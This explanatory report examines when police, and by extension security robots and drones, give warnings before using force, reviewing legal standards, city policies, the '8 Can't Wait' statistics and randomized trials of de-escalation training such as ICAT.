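# Warning before acting: how autonomous agents under threat should trade announced intentions against speed

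## What does it mean to announce an action, and why is there a trade-off?

A warning before the use of force tells a person that something unwelcome will happen to them unless they do a stated thing. Police officers give such warnings by voice, and under both American constitutional law and United Nations standards they should give one before shooting, when circumstances allow. Officers have long had to choose between announcing their next move and acting at once, and the designers of security robots, armed drones and programs that defend computer networks now face the same choice for machines that meet a threat. Announcing an action and waiting for a reaction may make the action unnecessary, but it may also give an attacker the few seconds they need.

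Suppose a man is standing in a railway station holding a kitchen knife. A police officer is eight metres away, and a traveller wearing headphones is sitting on a bench behind the man. The officer calls out, "Police. Put the knife down or I will use the Taser." This is an *announcement*, which is any signal by word, light, sound or movement that tells people what will happen next. It is also a *warning*, because it states a bad consequence and a condition the man can still meet to avoid it. The man is the *addressee*, and putting the knife down in the time he has is *compliance*. If the officer had shouted only "Police, halt", that would have been a command, and the man would have had to guess the consequence.

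A security robot in the officer's place would be an *agent*, a system that chooses and carries out actions itself. It might speak the same sentence, flash a light, or turn towards the man and roll forward. The robot's *legibility* is how quickly and correctly the man and the traveller can infer from this what it intends. A siren may announce that something is about to happen but have very little legibility, because nobody who hears it knows what will happen or to whom.

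### What the announcement buys and what it costs

The most obvious benefit of a warning is that the man may put down the knife. The January 2021 *Recommendation* from the Office of Police Oversight in Austin, Texas, gave a reasonable opportunity to comply voluntarily as the main purpose of a warning. Its proposed wording also covered the other people present. A warning tells bystanders and fellow officers that someone is about to fire, so the traveller on the bench can move if she hears it.

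Fellow officers and the person being warned need different words. In Oklahoma City, the police chief had directed officers to announce less-lethal weapons, mainly so that other responders would know a colleague was about to use one. The City of Oklahoma City's *Public Safety Partnership Recommendation No. 2* includes consultants' advice that a warning should also let the subject understand the consequences and consider whether to comply. An officer who shouts the name of a weapon to alert a partner may not give the subject any information to act on.

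An announcement also gives other people a chance to stop a mistake. The Cleveland Division of Police's general order *Use of Force* (2023) requires every officer at a scene to take reasonable action to stop force that appears to break the rules. A colleague who has heard the intention can object before the force is used. For a robot or a drone, the colleague may be a remote operator with a stop button, which may only be useful during the warning period. The person being warned can object too, but the pause does little good if the officer or machine takes in no information during it. The *National Consensus Policy and Discussion Paper on Use of Force* (2017), a template that eleven American police leadership and labour organisations wrote together and revised in 2020, describes the case of Graham, a diabetic man whom police handcuffed and injured while he was trying to tell them about his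 condition.

Finally, a warning makes the action easier to review afterwards. The Austin office wanted officers to write down that they had given a warning, or why they had not, and how the person responded. A body-camera recording of the warning shows what condition the officer set before anyone knew the outcome, so a reviewer can check whether the person failed to meet it.

The first drawback of a warning is that it takes time. The officer needs a few seconds to speak, and the man needs more to understand and move. If he is about to stab the traveller, those seconds may decide whether she lives. *Delay risk* is the added chance that an attack succeeds because the agent warned before acting. It includes attacks that the warning itself set off, because an announcement reveals where the officer is, which weapon to expect and roughly when, and an attacker can use that to rush forward or seize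 the traveller. *Community Feedback and Final Recommendations* reports that residents who opposed the Austin office's proposal raised both concerns, saying that officers may lack the time to warn and that a warning could put them at a tactical disadvantage.

A warning can provoke as well as inform, because a frightened or intoxicated person may hear only a threat. The *National Consensus Policy* cautions that even standing too close to an agitated person can make them feel threatened.

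Announcing an action also puts the agent's credibility at stake. If an officer says "or I will shoot" and does not shoot, everyone present learns that such warnings can be empty. If a robot repeats an unenforced threat every night, the whole neighbourhood learns the same thing. It is worse, however, for an agent to carry out a threat to protect its reputation after the danger has passed. Cleveland's order addresses both problems. Officers may not display a firearm unless they reasonably believe that the situation may escalate to the point where deadly force would be lawful, which rules out most bluffing with a gun. They must also reduce force as the danger diminishes, whatever they said a moment earlier.

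The trade-off is hard because a warning helps a confused man but gives a determined attacker something to exploit, and the officer often cannot tell which of them is holding the knife. Distance can reduce the risk of giving a warning. In the *National Consensus Policy*'s own example, officers facing a person with a knife greatly reduce the risk to themselves by stepping back, and can then consider other options before resorting to force. This makes a warning less risky only for the officer, because the traveller on the bench is still as close to the knife as she was before.

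### The rule that human police follow

American law settled on its formula in a case where an officer gave a warning and then killed a boy who posed no danger. On the night of October 3, 1974, Memphis officer Elton Hymon answered a call about a prowler and saw fifteen-year-old Edward Garner crouching at the foot of a six-foot fence. Hymon could see the boy's face and hands by flashlight and was "reasonably sure" that he was unarmed. He called out "police, halt". Garner began to climb, and Hymon shot him in the back of the head. A Tennessee statute allowed an officer to use "all the necessary means" of arrest if the suspect fled after being given notice, so the notice in effect licensed the force. The trial court reasoned similarly, finding that Garner had assumed the risk of being shot at when he tried to vault the fence.

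The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985) that police may shoot to prevent an escape only if doing so is necessary and they have probable cause, a reasonable factual basis, to believe that the suspect poses a significant threat of death or serious injury. The majority also required that, "where feasible, some warning has been given". An officer must therefore give a warning when feasible, but the warning cannot justify force that other facts do not. The same principle applies to machines, because a designer might be tempted to treat an ignored warning as proof of hostile intent.

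The justices did not define "feasible" or "some". The *National Consensus Policy* reads *Garner* as requiring officers, whenever feasible, to identify themselves, warn that they intend to use deadly force and demand that the person stop, which is much more than the opinion's "some warning". It also spells out a *feasibility exception*, the clause in most such rules that excuses a missing warning. Under this exception, an officer may fire without delay if speaking would increase the risk to the officer or someone else.

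The most careful wording at the international level is Principle 10 of the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990), which are guidance for governments and not a treaty. The principle covers the situations in which officials may use firearms at all, chiefly an imminent threat of death or serious injury. Officials must say who they are and make plain that they are about to shoot, early enough for the person to take notice and respond. They may leave the warning out in these cases:

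- It would "unduly" place the officials themselves at risk. The adverb matters, because it implies that officers should accept some added danger in order to warn. Whether a machine, which has no life to lose, may claim this excuse is an open question.
- It would create a risk of death or serious harm to other people. Here the text has no "unduly", but the harm has to be grave.
- It would be clearly inappropriate or pointless in the circumstances of the incident.

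The last of these is the loosest. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Use of Deadly Force and Firearms* gives a clear version: deputies need not warn a person if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person already knows that they are officers and that they may use deadly force. A harder case is the person who cannot take in the warning. A deaf man cannot hear a shout, but that hardly means an officer may shoot him without warning when a raised hand or a light might have reached him. One parent told the Austin office about a daughter who does not look disabled but has a listening disorder that affects her ability to follow directions in time.

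Principle 10 and *Garner* both concern lethal weapons, but the *National Consensus Policy* has a separate rule for force in general. Officers must allow a person "time and opportunity to submit to verbal commands before force is used". The accompanying paper notes that this pause also matters after an officer uses an electrical weapon, because the person shocked may be physically unable to obey the next order. The policy's exceptions are broader than the United Nations' list. An officer may skip the pause to protect someone, or where waiting would lead to the destruction of evidence, the escape of a suspect or the commission of a crime. These broader exceptions make some sense when the force is a wrist lock, but they would be alarming as grounds for shooting without warning.

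### How the wording changes from city to city

Police departments define "feasible" differently, and small differences in wording greatly shift the balance between warning and speed. Cleveland requires a verbal warning before any force, when it is feasible and "would not increase the danger to officers or others". Read literally, this exception is broad, because almost any delay near a man with a knife increases the danger a little, and the order has no qualifier like "unduly". But the duty to warn is also broad, because it covers all force. Oklahoma City's consultants defended that breadth on the grounds that officers tend to use lesser force against lesser threats, when they have more time to speak and see whether the person obeys. They added that a rule for all force is simpler and lets the habit become automatic.

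Northampton, Massachusetts, excuses an officer from giving a warning if the officer reasonably believes that speaking would put someone's safety in jeopardy, or if the officer "has to make a split-second decision", according to its policy as quoted by the City of Oklahoma City. The second exception does not consider how the officer came to have so little time. An officer who runs up to the man in the station creates a split-second decision that an officer behind a ticket barrier would not face. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice's model policy *Physical Force, Speaking Techniques, and Chokeholds* makes the related point that officers who hasten the need for force limit the information and options they could have had.

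In 2021, Austin's oversight office criticised an order that told officers to warn before using deadly force where feasible, but said they did not have to mention deadly force specifically. The office found this too vague to guide officers in a life-or-death moment, and noted that the department had written fuller instructions for Tasers than for guns. Its proposed replacement would have required a warning before an officer fired a gun unless deadly force was immediately necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury *and* the warning would add to the danger. Both conditions would have to hold for an officer to skip the warning, whereas in Northampton either one is enough. The office offered a model warning ("Austin Police! Drop the weapon or I'll shoot!") and wanted officers to have a reasonable basis for believing that the person had understood it.

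Among residents surveyed, 49% said the existing rule made them feel safe and 47% said they did not feel safe. Another version of the order, on the City of Austin website, keeps the sentence about not needing to mention deadly force but adds that one officer should do the talking, so that orders do not conflict or drown each other out. The 2021 criticism predates later policy changes. The Austin Police Department's *General Orders* list a revision of the firearms order in April 2022, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin City Council briefed on APD use of force policy updates* reported broader changes to the force policies from January 1, 2026.

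### A warning, a conversation and a step up in force

Police documents often don't distinguish between three things that an officer in the station might do. He might warn the man. He might try *verbal engagement*, which means talking with the man, such as by asking his name, saying that he wants to help, and listening to the answer. This need not contain any threat. Or he might use *graduated force*, which means starting with the mildest means and moving to stronger ones only if those fail. For example, he might draw the Taser, then fire it, then turn to his gun.

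A warning changes what a man holding a knife expects to happen if he keeps it, while a friendly question tries to change how he feels about the people in front of him. The two can interfere with each other, since "I want to help you" sounds less convincing just after "or I'll shoot". Some police guidance nevertheless groups warnings with persuasion. A Rhode Island police order titled *Use Of Force* lists "persuasion/warnings/commands" as a single force option, one line above pepper spray. The *National Consensus Policy* counts warnings, persuasion and tactical repositioning as *de-escalation*, the general name for words and tactics that settle an encounter with little or no force.

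The Stanford model policy tells officers to try persuasion first, then a clear command, then physical restraint, and allows strikes or kicks only after that. It makes an exception at the physical stages for imminent bodily harm. The policy separates these stages more clearly than most, and it also distinguishes failing to comply with a command from actively refusing it, because a person may not have heard or understood. The *National Consensus Policy* "strongly" discourages a fixed ladder, or continuum, because officers may think they have to climb every rung while someone is trying to kill them. Both policies allow an officer to skip steps in an emergency, but they differ over whether to guard against officers hesitating or starting with too much force.

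Some announcements are also actions, such as a warning shot, which sends a message by firing a bullet. The consensus policy permits warning shots under strict conditions, including that deadly force would already be justified, while Cleveland bans them outright.

The mixture of terms makes the research hard to interpret. In their review of the field, *Reassessing Police De-escalation Training* (2026), Robin Engel, a criminologist who moderated the meetings behind the consensus policy, and Jennifer Cherkauskas list twelve definitions of de-escalation from different sources. They also describe a study of more than 1,300 force reports from Oklahoma City, in which supervisors recorded some form of de-escalation in nearly 90% of incidents. The figure suggests that de-escalation is routine there, but it cannot show whether de-escalation works, because every report describes an encounter that ended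 in force. It also does not distinguish threats from kind words.

Each practice also has its own kind of evidence. For rules that require a warning, researchers mostly compare departments with different written policies. Engel and Cherkauskas find that restrictive force policies in general are highly correlated with less frequent and less severe force. But a department that adopts a warning rule has often adopted other limits as well, so it is harder to establish whether the warning rule itself saves lives. For conversation, the evidence comes largely from evaluations of training courses. A review in 2020 found 64 evaluations of de-escalation training, mainly in nursing and psychiatry and none involving police, so the police studies are nearly all recent. They test whole courses, and talking is only one part of each. For graduated force, much of the evidence comes from records of what officers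 used and what happened next. The risk of a false comparison is greatest here, because officers use stronger means in encounters that were already more dangerous.

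## Do rules that require a warning before shooting save lives?

Researchers who compare American police departments have not shown whether a written warning rule, by itself, reduces the number of people police kill. Most of them tested the rule as part of a package of reforms. They also measured what was in each department's manual, which may differ from what its officers said before they fired.

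### The comparison behind "8 Can't Wait"

The best-known claim comes from the police reform group Campaign Zero. In *Examining the Role of Use of Force Policies in Ending Police Violence* (2016), its co-founder Samuel Sinyangwe compared 91 of the largest city police departments in the United States. He asked 100 departments for their force policies, received 94, and dropped three that were heavily redacted. He checked each policy for eight restrictions, including a duty to give a verbal warning, when possible, before using deadly force. Fifty-six departments required such a warning. He then counted the people each department killed between January 1, 2015 and July 15, 2016, using databases kept by The Guardian and The Washington Post.

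For each of the eight rules, departments with the rule killed fewer people per resident than departments without it. The gap was 25% for requiring officers to report threats of force as well as uses of force, 25% for requiring them to exhaust other means before shooting, and 22% for banning chokeholds. These were the three largest gaps, so the gap for warnings was at most 22%. When Sinyangwe divided killings by arrests instead of population, only six of the eight rules were still associated with fewer killings, and he does not name the other two in the text.

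His statistical model counted how many of the eight restrictions each department had, so it did not test the warning rule separately. It was a negative binomial regression, a standard method for counts that vary widely from place to place, and it controlled for population, arrests, the size of the force, assaults on officers, the share of minority residents, income and inequality. The coefficient on the number of restrictions was −0.157. Since exp(−0.157) is about 0.85, each additional restriction was associated with about 15% fewer killings. A department with all eight would have exp(−0.157 × 8), or about 0.28, times as many killings as a department with none, a reduction of 72%.

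This calculation assigns every rule the same 15% reduction. A department moved up one point on the scale whether it required warnings or banned chokeholds, so warnings would appear to save lives even if only the chokehold bans did. The 72% is also very uncertain. The coefficient had a standard error of 0.074, so the 95% interval for the reduction, calculated with the same formula, runs from 9% to 91%. Only about a third of the departments had four or more of the policies, so the estimate for all eight depends heavily on the model's assumption that each extra rule has the same proportional effect.

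The 72% figure became famous in June 2020, after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd and Campaign Zero promoted the eight rules under the slogan "8 Can't Wait". Route Fifty's *Cities Respond to ‘8 Can’t Wait’ Campaign* (2020) reported that some policy researchers and data scientists objected that the model extrapolated too much from limited data. The community organiser Cherrell Brown and Philip McHarris, a doctoral candidate at Yale, published an open letter asking the group to recall the campaign or tone down its claims. They argued that 18 months of data was too little, and that the protests that began in Ferguson had probably skewed it. Gizmodo reported that the campaign then took the figure off its graphics. The essay *Why 8 Won't Work* says the organisers also apologised for detracting from other activists' work and described the eight rules as a short-term way to reduce harm.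 Campaign Zero's *8 Can't Wait Becomes the Defining Policy Initiative of the Movement* nevertheless repeated the number as a 72% fall in "police violence", although Sinyangwe had modelled only killings.

Other critics thought the rules were weak. In Human Rights Watch's *US Reject #8CantWait Policing Program* (2020), the researcher John Raphling called the programme "so superficial as to be meaningless", and the organisation complained that the programme relied almost entirely on officers' discretion and on departments policing themselves. This objection is especially strong for warnings, because the officer who is about to shoot also decides whether there is time to give one. The campaign had little direct evidence for its warning rule. In *The Research Basis for More Restrictive Use of Force Standards*, it cited studies of outcomes for several of its rules, but for warnings it cited only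 legal and public-health arguments and Sinyangwe's own analysis.

### Why a snapshot cannot show cause

Sinyangwe's study was cross-sectional. He measured each department's rules and killings over roughly the same period and did not track what happened when a department changed its rules. A reform-minded chief who writes a warning rule might also discipline officers who shoot carelessly and promote those who are good at talking. That city may then have fewer killings even if the rule itself has no effect. Sinyangwe acknowledged this problem and asked for research on whether the policies themselves or the culture and leadership behind them made the difference. A brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2023) makes the same criticism of comparisons between departments, which can confuse the effect of a policy with the character of the places that adopt it.

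A researcher can adjust only for measured differences between cities. Neil, MacDonald and Braga (2025), in *Sources of Organizational Variability in Fatal Police Shootings in the USA*, studied 2,727 agencies from 2015 to 2020 and found that their rates of fatal shootings differed mainly because of social context, especially crime, emergency calls, officers per resident and the prevalence of guns. Sinyangwe's model included arrests and the number of officers, but not emergency calls or guns. If departments in places with many guns were less likely to write warning rules, his estimate of the rules' benefit would have included some of the benefit of having fewer guns.

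Reforms also tend to arrive together. Sutton and Dahir (2025), in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, found that the share of large departments restricting chokeholds rose from 22% in 2015–2016 to 92% in 2023, and that rules requiring officers to stop a colleague's excessive force spread almost as fast. They coded 22 features of force policy in the 100 largest cities, but not whether a warning was required, so their database cannot help separate that rule from the other reforms.

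The national evidence has the same problem. The campaign cited research finding that police killings fell by 16% after the Supreme Court decided *Garner* in 1985. But *Garner* both called for warnings and limited the shooting of fleeing suspects, and that limit alone could easily explain the whole drop.

Sinyangwe also reported that officers in departments with more of the eight rules were less likely to be assaulted or to die in the line of duty. One might expect the opposite if the delay from giving a warning put officers at much greater risk. But *Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024) points out that Sinyangwe presented these results as simple graphs, without the adjustments he had made for killings by police. The pattern may therefore exist because safer cities find it easier to adopt restrictive rules.

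### What later studies found

Kelsay, Silver and Butler (2023), in *Reducing Officer-Involved Deaths of Civilians in Urban Areas*, used a Bayesian model of 66 departments that gave each department its own starting level of deaths. They forecast that additional policies would reduce deaths by only about 5 to 10. Their data ran from 2013 to 2019, and they found no significant effect for warning rules or for continuums (fixed ladders of force), according to *Action or Distraction?* (Chovatia, 2025), an undergraduate honours thesis at Duke University.

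Chovatia's account of that null result does not match Kelsay and colleagues' abstract very well. In the abstract, they describe a model of eight policies and name seven that could reduce deaths, including limits on foot and vehicle pursuits and the use of community surveys. They mention neither warnings nor continuums. Chovatia reports that they found benefits from two policies that are missing from this list, and no effect from three more. It is hard to see how both descriptions could fit the same eight policies, so the reported null result for warnings should carry little weight.

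*Can 8 Wait?*, by McCreary, Craig and colleagues, examined 65 agencies in Florida, nearly all chosen because they took part in an FBI programme that collects reports of deaths, serious injuries and gunfire by police. Forty agencies, or 61.5%, required a verbal warning when feasible, which made it the least common of the eight rules. Three rules were associated with significantly fewer reports of force: exhausting alternatives, requiring de-escalation and using a continuum. The warning rule was not among them. The team used a Poisson model, which assumes that counts vary no more than they would by chance. Police data often vary more, and the model then makes weak associations look more certain than they are. The team also cautioned that they had too few observations for reliable results.

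Shelfer's doctoral dissertation gives the most detailed result for warnings. Of the 619 American city police departments with at least 100 full-time officers, it covers the 114 that had published both a force policy and usable force data for the same year, with years ranging from 2017 to 2023. Departments with a warning rule recorded 58.0 force incidents per 1,000 arrests, against 55.1 in departments without one, a difference that was far from statistically significant. However, only 14 departments lacked the rule, and a rough 95% interval calculated from the published averages runs from about 39% fewer incidents with the rule to 49% more, so the rule could have a large benefit or a large harm that this comparison did not detect.

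The outcome measured is also a poor match for the rule. Shelfer counted all physical force, from tackles to gunfire, and there is little reason to expect a duty to warn before shooting to change how often officers wrestle someone to the ground. The way departments counted force affected the results more than any of the eight rules did. Departments that reported all physical force recorded nearly twice as many incidents as those that reported it only when someone was hurt or claimed to be.

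Deaths are closer to the purpose of a warning rule, but Shelfer had data on them from only 42 departments, six of which had no such rule. Departments with and without the rule again did not differ significantly in deaths, or in injuries to officers or citizens. Shelfer also combined all eight policies into a single score and adjusted for crime, region, disadvantage and other factors. A one-point rise in the score went with 4% fewer force incidents, but the interval ran from 45% fewer to 68% more. Shelfer concluded that the results did not support the claim that restrictive policies reduce force, and added that the sample was too small to detect small effects.

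Chovatia's study is less vulnerable to the problem of comparing unlike cities. The thesis covers 94 large cities and uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change after 2020 in cities that adopted the policy with the change over the same period in cities that did not. A city's lasting characteristics, such as a cautious police culture, do not affect the comparison because they were present both before and after 2020. The data on killings run from 2013 to 2023, while the data on shootings cover 86 of the cities and stop in 2022.

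No single policy had a significant effect on either outcome. But every city that adopted a warning rule after 2020 also adopted a chokehold ban, so the model could only estimate what the warning rule added to the ban. The policy data recorded only whether a department made each change before or after 2020, so the model treated a rule written in 2022 as if it had applied since 2020. The method also assumes that, without the reforms, shootings in both groups of cities would have followed parallel trends. That is doubtful for a period of mass protests, when the cities under the most pressure may have been the ones that changed their rules.

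Chovatia found fewer shootings in cities that combined a chokehold ban with de-escalation or reporting rules. But these estimates were unstable, and one changed sign when Chovatia let the effects vary with the Black share of the population.

### Conflicting results for force continuums

The findings on use-of-force continuums conflict. In Florida, continuums were associated with fewer reports of force. In Shelfer's study, departments with a continuum recorded more force than those without, at 69 incidents per 1,000 arrests compared with 52, but the difference was no longer significant after statistical adjustment. Shelfer suggests that a continuum may make it clearer to officers which actions they have to report, which would raise recorded force without any change in behaviour. An earlier study by William Terrill and Eugene Paoline, which Shelfer describes, found that officers used force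 less often in a department with an explicit, restrictive continuum than in two departments with looser ones. With only three departments, almost any other difference between them could explain that result.

Sinyangwe found a use-of-force continuum in 77 of 91 departments, or 85%, while Shelfer found one in only 32%. Some departments may have abandoned theirs between the two studies, but the two authors may also have defined the term differently. Chovatia could not test the effect of continuums because no city in the sample changed its policy on them after 2020.

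### Why a useful rule could leave no trace

A null result is less informative here because *Garner* already required every American officer to warn where feasible. Officers in Shelfer's 14 departments without a written rule had a similar duty and may have learned it in training. These studies therefore compare departments that repeat a national rule in their manuals with departments that leave it out. If officers in both groups already warned people at about the same rate, the studies would find no difference even if warnings saved many lives.

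The feasibility exception narrows the difference further. Campaign Zero came to recommend a warning in all situations, a stricter rule than the one Sinyangwe had studied, but every warning rule in Shelfer's sample applied only when a warning was feasible. Sutton and Dahir describe a case from May 2024 that shows how much this exception can leave to the officer. Roger Fortson, a US Air Force member, opened his front door in Fort Walton Beach, Florida, holding a legally owned gun at his side, and a sheriff's deputy shot him dead three seconds later. The sheriff's office found the shooting unreasonable and dismissed the deputy. A rule with a feasibility exception would have left the deputy to judge, within those three seconds, whether there was time to speak and wait for an answer.

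Officers may also disregard a rule that their leaders do not support. In 1973, as Shelfer recounts, Philadelphia stopped letting its police shoot any fleeing felon and allowed them to shoot only in immediate defence of life. Shootings rose. The mayor, Frank Rizzo, openly favoured rough policing, and the city abolished the policy a year later. When a reform-minded commissioner restored it after Rizzo left office, shootings fell and stayed low through the 1980s. This policy concerned when officers could shoot and did not test warnings, but if shootings can rise after a rule is introduced and fall after the same rule is restored, a study that codes only the wording of rules will miss much of what determines their effect.

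Killings are also too rare for most of these studies to detect a modest effect. In Chovatia's sample, police killed 0.038 people per 10,000 residents in 2019, or about two people a year in a city of half a million. If a warning rule prevented one killing in ten, that city would have about one fewer every five years, which is less than the annual count varies by chance. Adding more cities helps, but only if enough of them lack the rule or adopt it at different times.

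### The gap between a rule and a spoken warning

A written rule can save a life only if it leads an officer to give a warning that he or she would otherwise have left out, and the person hears it, understands it and has time to obey. Suppose officers give warnings in 60% of dangerous encounters, a new rule raises that share to 70%, and a warning prevents a shooting one time in five. Although warnings are effective in this example, the rule would reduce shootings by only about 2%, which is too small for any of the department comparisons to distinguish from zero.

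Policy writers and the public usually want to know about the spoken warning itself, but the regressions did not measure it because the researchers coded only policy documents. Body-camera video and written reports could show whether an officer gave a warning, but a researcher would have to decide what counts as one. The model policy in the Stanford Center for Racial Justice's *Firearms and Other Deadly Force* asks officers to identify themselves, give a clear command, state that they will shoot, and wait a reasonable time for the person to comply. An officer who shouts "Stop!" half a second before firing has arguably given some warning, but has not given the person time to obey. A study that grouped that shout with warnings that meet the model policy would probably underestimate what a proper warning can do.

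A study that looked only at shootings would leave out the encounters in which a warning worked, so every warning in its data would be one that failed to prevent a shot. Adding the encounters that ended peacefully would introduce the opposite bias. Officers tend to warn when they have distance, cover and a few seconds to spare, and those encounters were already less likely to end in gunfire. A simple comparison would therefore make warnings look more effective than they are. To avoid this, the researcher would have to compare cases with similar threats and similar amounts of time.

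Some departments already collect part of the data that such a study would need. In Shelfer's sample, 61 of the 114 departments required officers to file a report when they pointed a gun at someone, even if they did not fire. *Preventing the Use of Deadly Force* (Jennings and Rubado, 2017) linked this reporting requirement to fewer deaths from police gunfire. If officers also recorded what they said and how long the person had to respond, researchers could compare the encounters that ended after a warning with those that ended in a shot.

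## Does talking first reduce force and injuries?

Researchers have tested the effects of talking more directly than those of warning rules. Since 2019, several American police departments have trained some officers in de-escalation before others, so researchers could compare the two groups over the same months. After the training, officers used clearly less force in some cities but about as much as before in others, even where camera footage showed that they had become better at talking to people.

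### What officers learn

The course with the most evidence behind it is Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics, or ICAT. The Police Executive Research Forum, an American policing organisation, developed it in 2016. It covers encounters with people who are behaving erratically, for example because of mental illness, drugs or stress, and who are unarmed or have a weapon other than a gun. The man with the kitchen knife in the railway station could be a typical case.

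CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, lists seven modules in the training. After an introduction, officers learn a five-step decision-making routine: gather information, assess the threat, consider their legal powers and the department's rules, choose an option, then act and reassess. They also learn how to recognise a person in crisis and how to talk to one. Much of this is active listening, which means listening to understand and not just to reply. The tactics module covers planning on the way to a call, pausing to rethink when it is safe, working as a team, and keeping enough distance to respond if the person lunges, known as a "reactionary gap". Two modules added later cover people who try to provoke the police into killing them, and stepping in before a colleague makes a mistake.

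In the station, a trained officer might stop behind the ticket barrier, ask the man's name and what has happened, and listen to the answer. A second officer could move the traveller away from the bench while a third kept a Taser ready. The instructors do not tell officers to hold back when force is necessary. But an officer might say "Put the knife down or I will use the Taser" only late in such an encounter, or not at all.

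### How Louisville tested the course

The police department in Louisville, Kentucky, gave 1,049 officers 16 hours of ICAT de-escalation training in 2019. Because it could not train them all at once, Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2020) were able to run a *stepped-wedge trial*, reported in *Examining the Impact of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) De-escalation Training*. In this design, every unit gets the programme, but in a random order, so that the late units serve as controls for the early ones. The team sorted the city's nine patrol divisions into three similar groups and drew their order at random. The first group trained from February to May, the second from May to August, and the last from September to November.

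Suppose the first group had used force against ten people a month before the course and seven a month after it. If the untrained divisions went from ten to nine over the same period, some of the first group's decline would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect of training would then be 0.7 divided by 0.9, or 0.78, a 22% reduction rather than 30%.

Engel's team made this comparison for all the divisions together, using monthly counts from January 2018 to April 2020. Their model was a Poisson regression, which can be written as

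log(expected count) = β₀ + β₁T + θ + ρ

where T is 0 before a division's training and 1 afterwards, θ captures lasting differences between divisions, and ρ captures changes over time that all divisions share. For the number of people subjected to force, β₁ was −0.329. Since exp(−0.329) is about 0.72, force fell by 28%. Injuries to citizens fell by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%.

The 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, are wide. They run from 8% to 44% for the reduction in force and from 3% to 44% for the reduction in citizen injuries. The estimated effect on officer injuries is the largest of the three but the least certain, with an interval from a 60% reduction to a 1% increase.

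Most of the change was in hands-on force. Between 2018 and 2019, takedowns fell from 293 to 227 and empty-hand strikes from 154 to 121, while cases in which an officer used a gun rose from nine to ten. There were too few shootings for the trial to show whether the course prevents them. Louisville's force reports also record "verbal directions", which officers gave in about 90% of force cases in 2018 and 89% in 2019. Officers who used force had therefore nearly always said something beforehand, with or without the training.

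A random order prevents the department from choosing its calmest divisions to go first. But three groups can be arranged in only six orders, so the random order alone provides weak evidence, and the precision of the estimates depends on the model. In slides for the National Institute of Statistical Sciences, Engel listed two of the model's assumptions, that all divisions would have followed the same trend without training and that training shifts the count by a constant amount.

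Events in Louisville make the first assumption somewhat less plausible. The department restricted traffic stops in August 2019 and rewrote its force policy that October. These changes could bias the result if they affected some divisions more than others, and the new limits on traffic stops would probably matter more in divisions that made many of them. After November, no untrained divisions remained for comparison, and the last two months of data fall in the first weeks of the coronavirus pandemic.

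Arrests also fell by 11.5% as the training spread, which could explain part of the drop in force, because officers mostly use force while arresting someone. Engel and colleagues found that force fell by about a further 19% beyond the fall in arrests, but this difference was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, a one-tailed test at the 10% level.

### The replication in Indianapolis

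CrimeSolutions gave ICAT its top rating, "Effective", based on the Louisville trial alone. Engel and Corsaro also helped run a second trial in Indianapolis, where 1,563 officers took the course between May 2022 and May 2023. The department was short of staff, so it cut the training to eight hours and dropped the practice scenarios. Six districts, in three pairs, trained in random order.

Engel, Corsaro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Integrating Communications, Assessment, and Tactics (ICAT) Training*, found that over a follow-up of about a year, the number of people subjected to force fell by 19.6% and the number injured fell by 25.2%. Over about 18 months, the reductions were 18.3% and 21.8%. The estimates are more precise than Louisville's, with one-year intervals of 13% to 25% for force and 15% to 34% for injuries. The number of incidents in which an officer was hurt did not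 change significantly.

Arrests fell here too, by 15.3%, and the course's effect on force depends on why. If the training led officers to make fewer arrests, that is part of its benefit, and the full 19.6% reduction in force counts. If arrests fell for some other reason, such as the staff shortage, the course reduced force by only about 5% beyond what fewer arrests would have produced. Engel and colleagues give 5% to 19.6% as the plausible range, and the lower figure is not clearly different from zero. The evidence for a reduction in injuries is stronger, with a range of 11.5% to 25.2%.

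The long follow-up cannot isolate the effect of the course, because every district had finished it by May 2023 and there was no untrained district for comparison in 2024. In July 2023 the department also began requiring officers to record their de-escalation tactics in every force report, which Engel and colleagues describe as a constant reminder to use them. This requirement could have reduced force by itself. Nearly half of the total drop came from one district, Northeast, where the monthly average fell from 41 people to 28. Northeast already had by far the highest count, and unusually high counts often fall without any intervention.

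The result is more puzzling because fewer than half of the officers said the course had taught them anything new. Their attitudes to using force improved straight afterwards but were mostly back where they had started four months later, although only a third of the patrol officers answered that last survey. If the course worked, it may have done so more by telling officers what their commanders expected than by changing their minds. Officers in the focus groups said the department already emphasised de-escalation in its other training and its policies.

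### Results from other cities

Engel and Cherkauskas found eight field studies, including ones in Louisville and Indianapolis, that were rigorous enough to show whether a course changes what officers do. The reviewers had worked on some of these studies, including one in Cincinnati that found no benefit.

| City and course | Officers trained | Hours | Force | People injured | Officers injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
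| Louisville, ICAT | 1,049 | 16 | −28% | −26% | −36% |
| Indianapolis, ICAT | 1,563 | 8 | −20% | −25% | No clear change |
| Camden County, ICAT | 432 | Not stated | −40% for the department | Not measured | Not measured |
| Chicago, Situational Decision-Making | 2,070 | 16 | −23% | Not measured | −48% (days off work) |
| Tempe, PATROL | 216 | 10 | No overall change | −58% | No clear change |
| Virginia Beach, Basic Skills of Influence | 294 | 11 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
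| Fayetteville and Tucson, T3 | 451 | 13–27 | No clear change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Cincinnati, a course based on ICAT | 893 | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Force fell in four of the eight studies. Three of those four trained more than a thousand officers, while the studies that found no drop were all smaller. A small trial can easily miss a 20% reduction, so "no clear change" in Tempe or Virginia Beach does not mean the course had no effect. Small size is a less convincing explanation in Cincinnati, with 893 officers. Engel and Cherkauskas suggest that the department spread its three sessions over too long a period for officers to retain the skills.

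The Chicago trial, by Oeindrila Dube, Sandy Jo MacArthur and Anuj Shah, is the largest, and its design was stronger than Camden's or Cincinnati's because officers were randomly assigned to the training. Its course also focused the least on talking. Officers learned to notice their own stress, distrust their first impression of an ambiguous scene and consider other explanations before responding. The training reduced force by 23%, which suggests that part of the effect of de-escalation courses may come from better thinking, regardless of what officers say.

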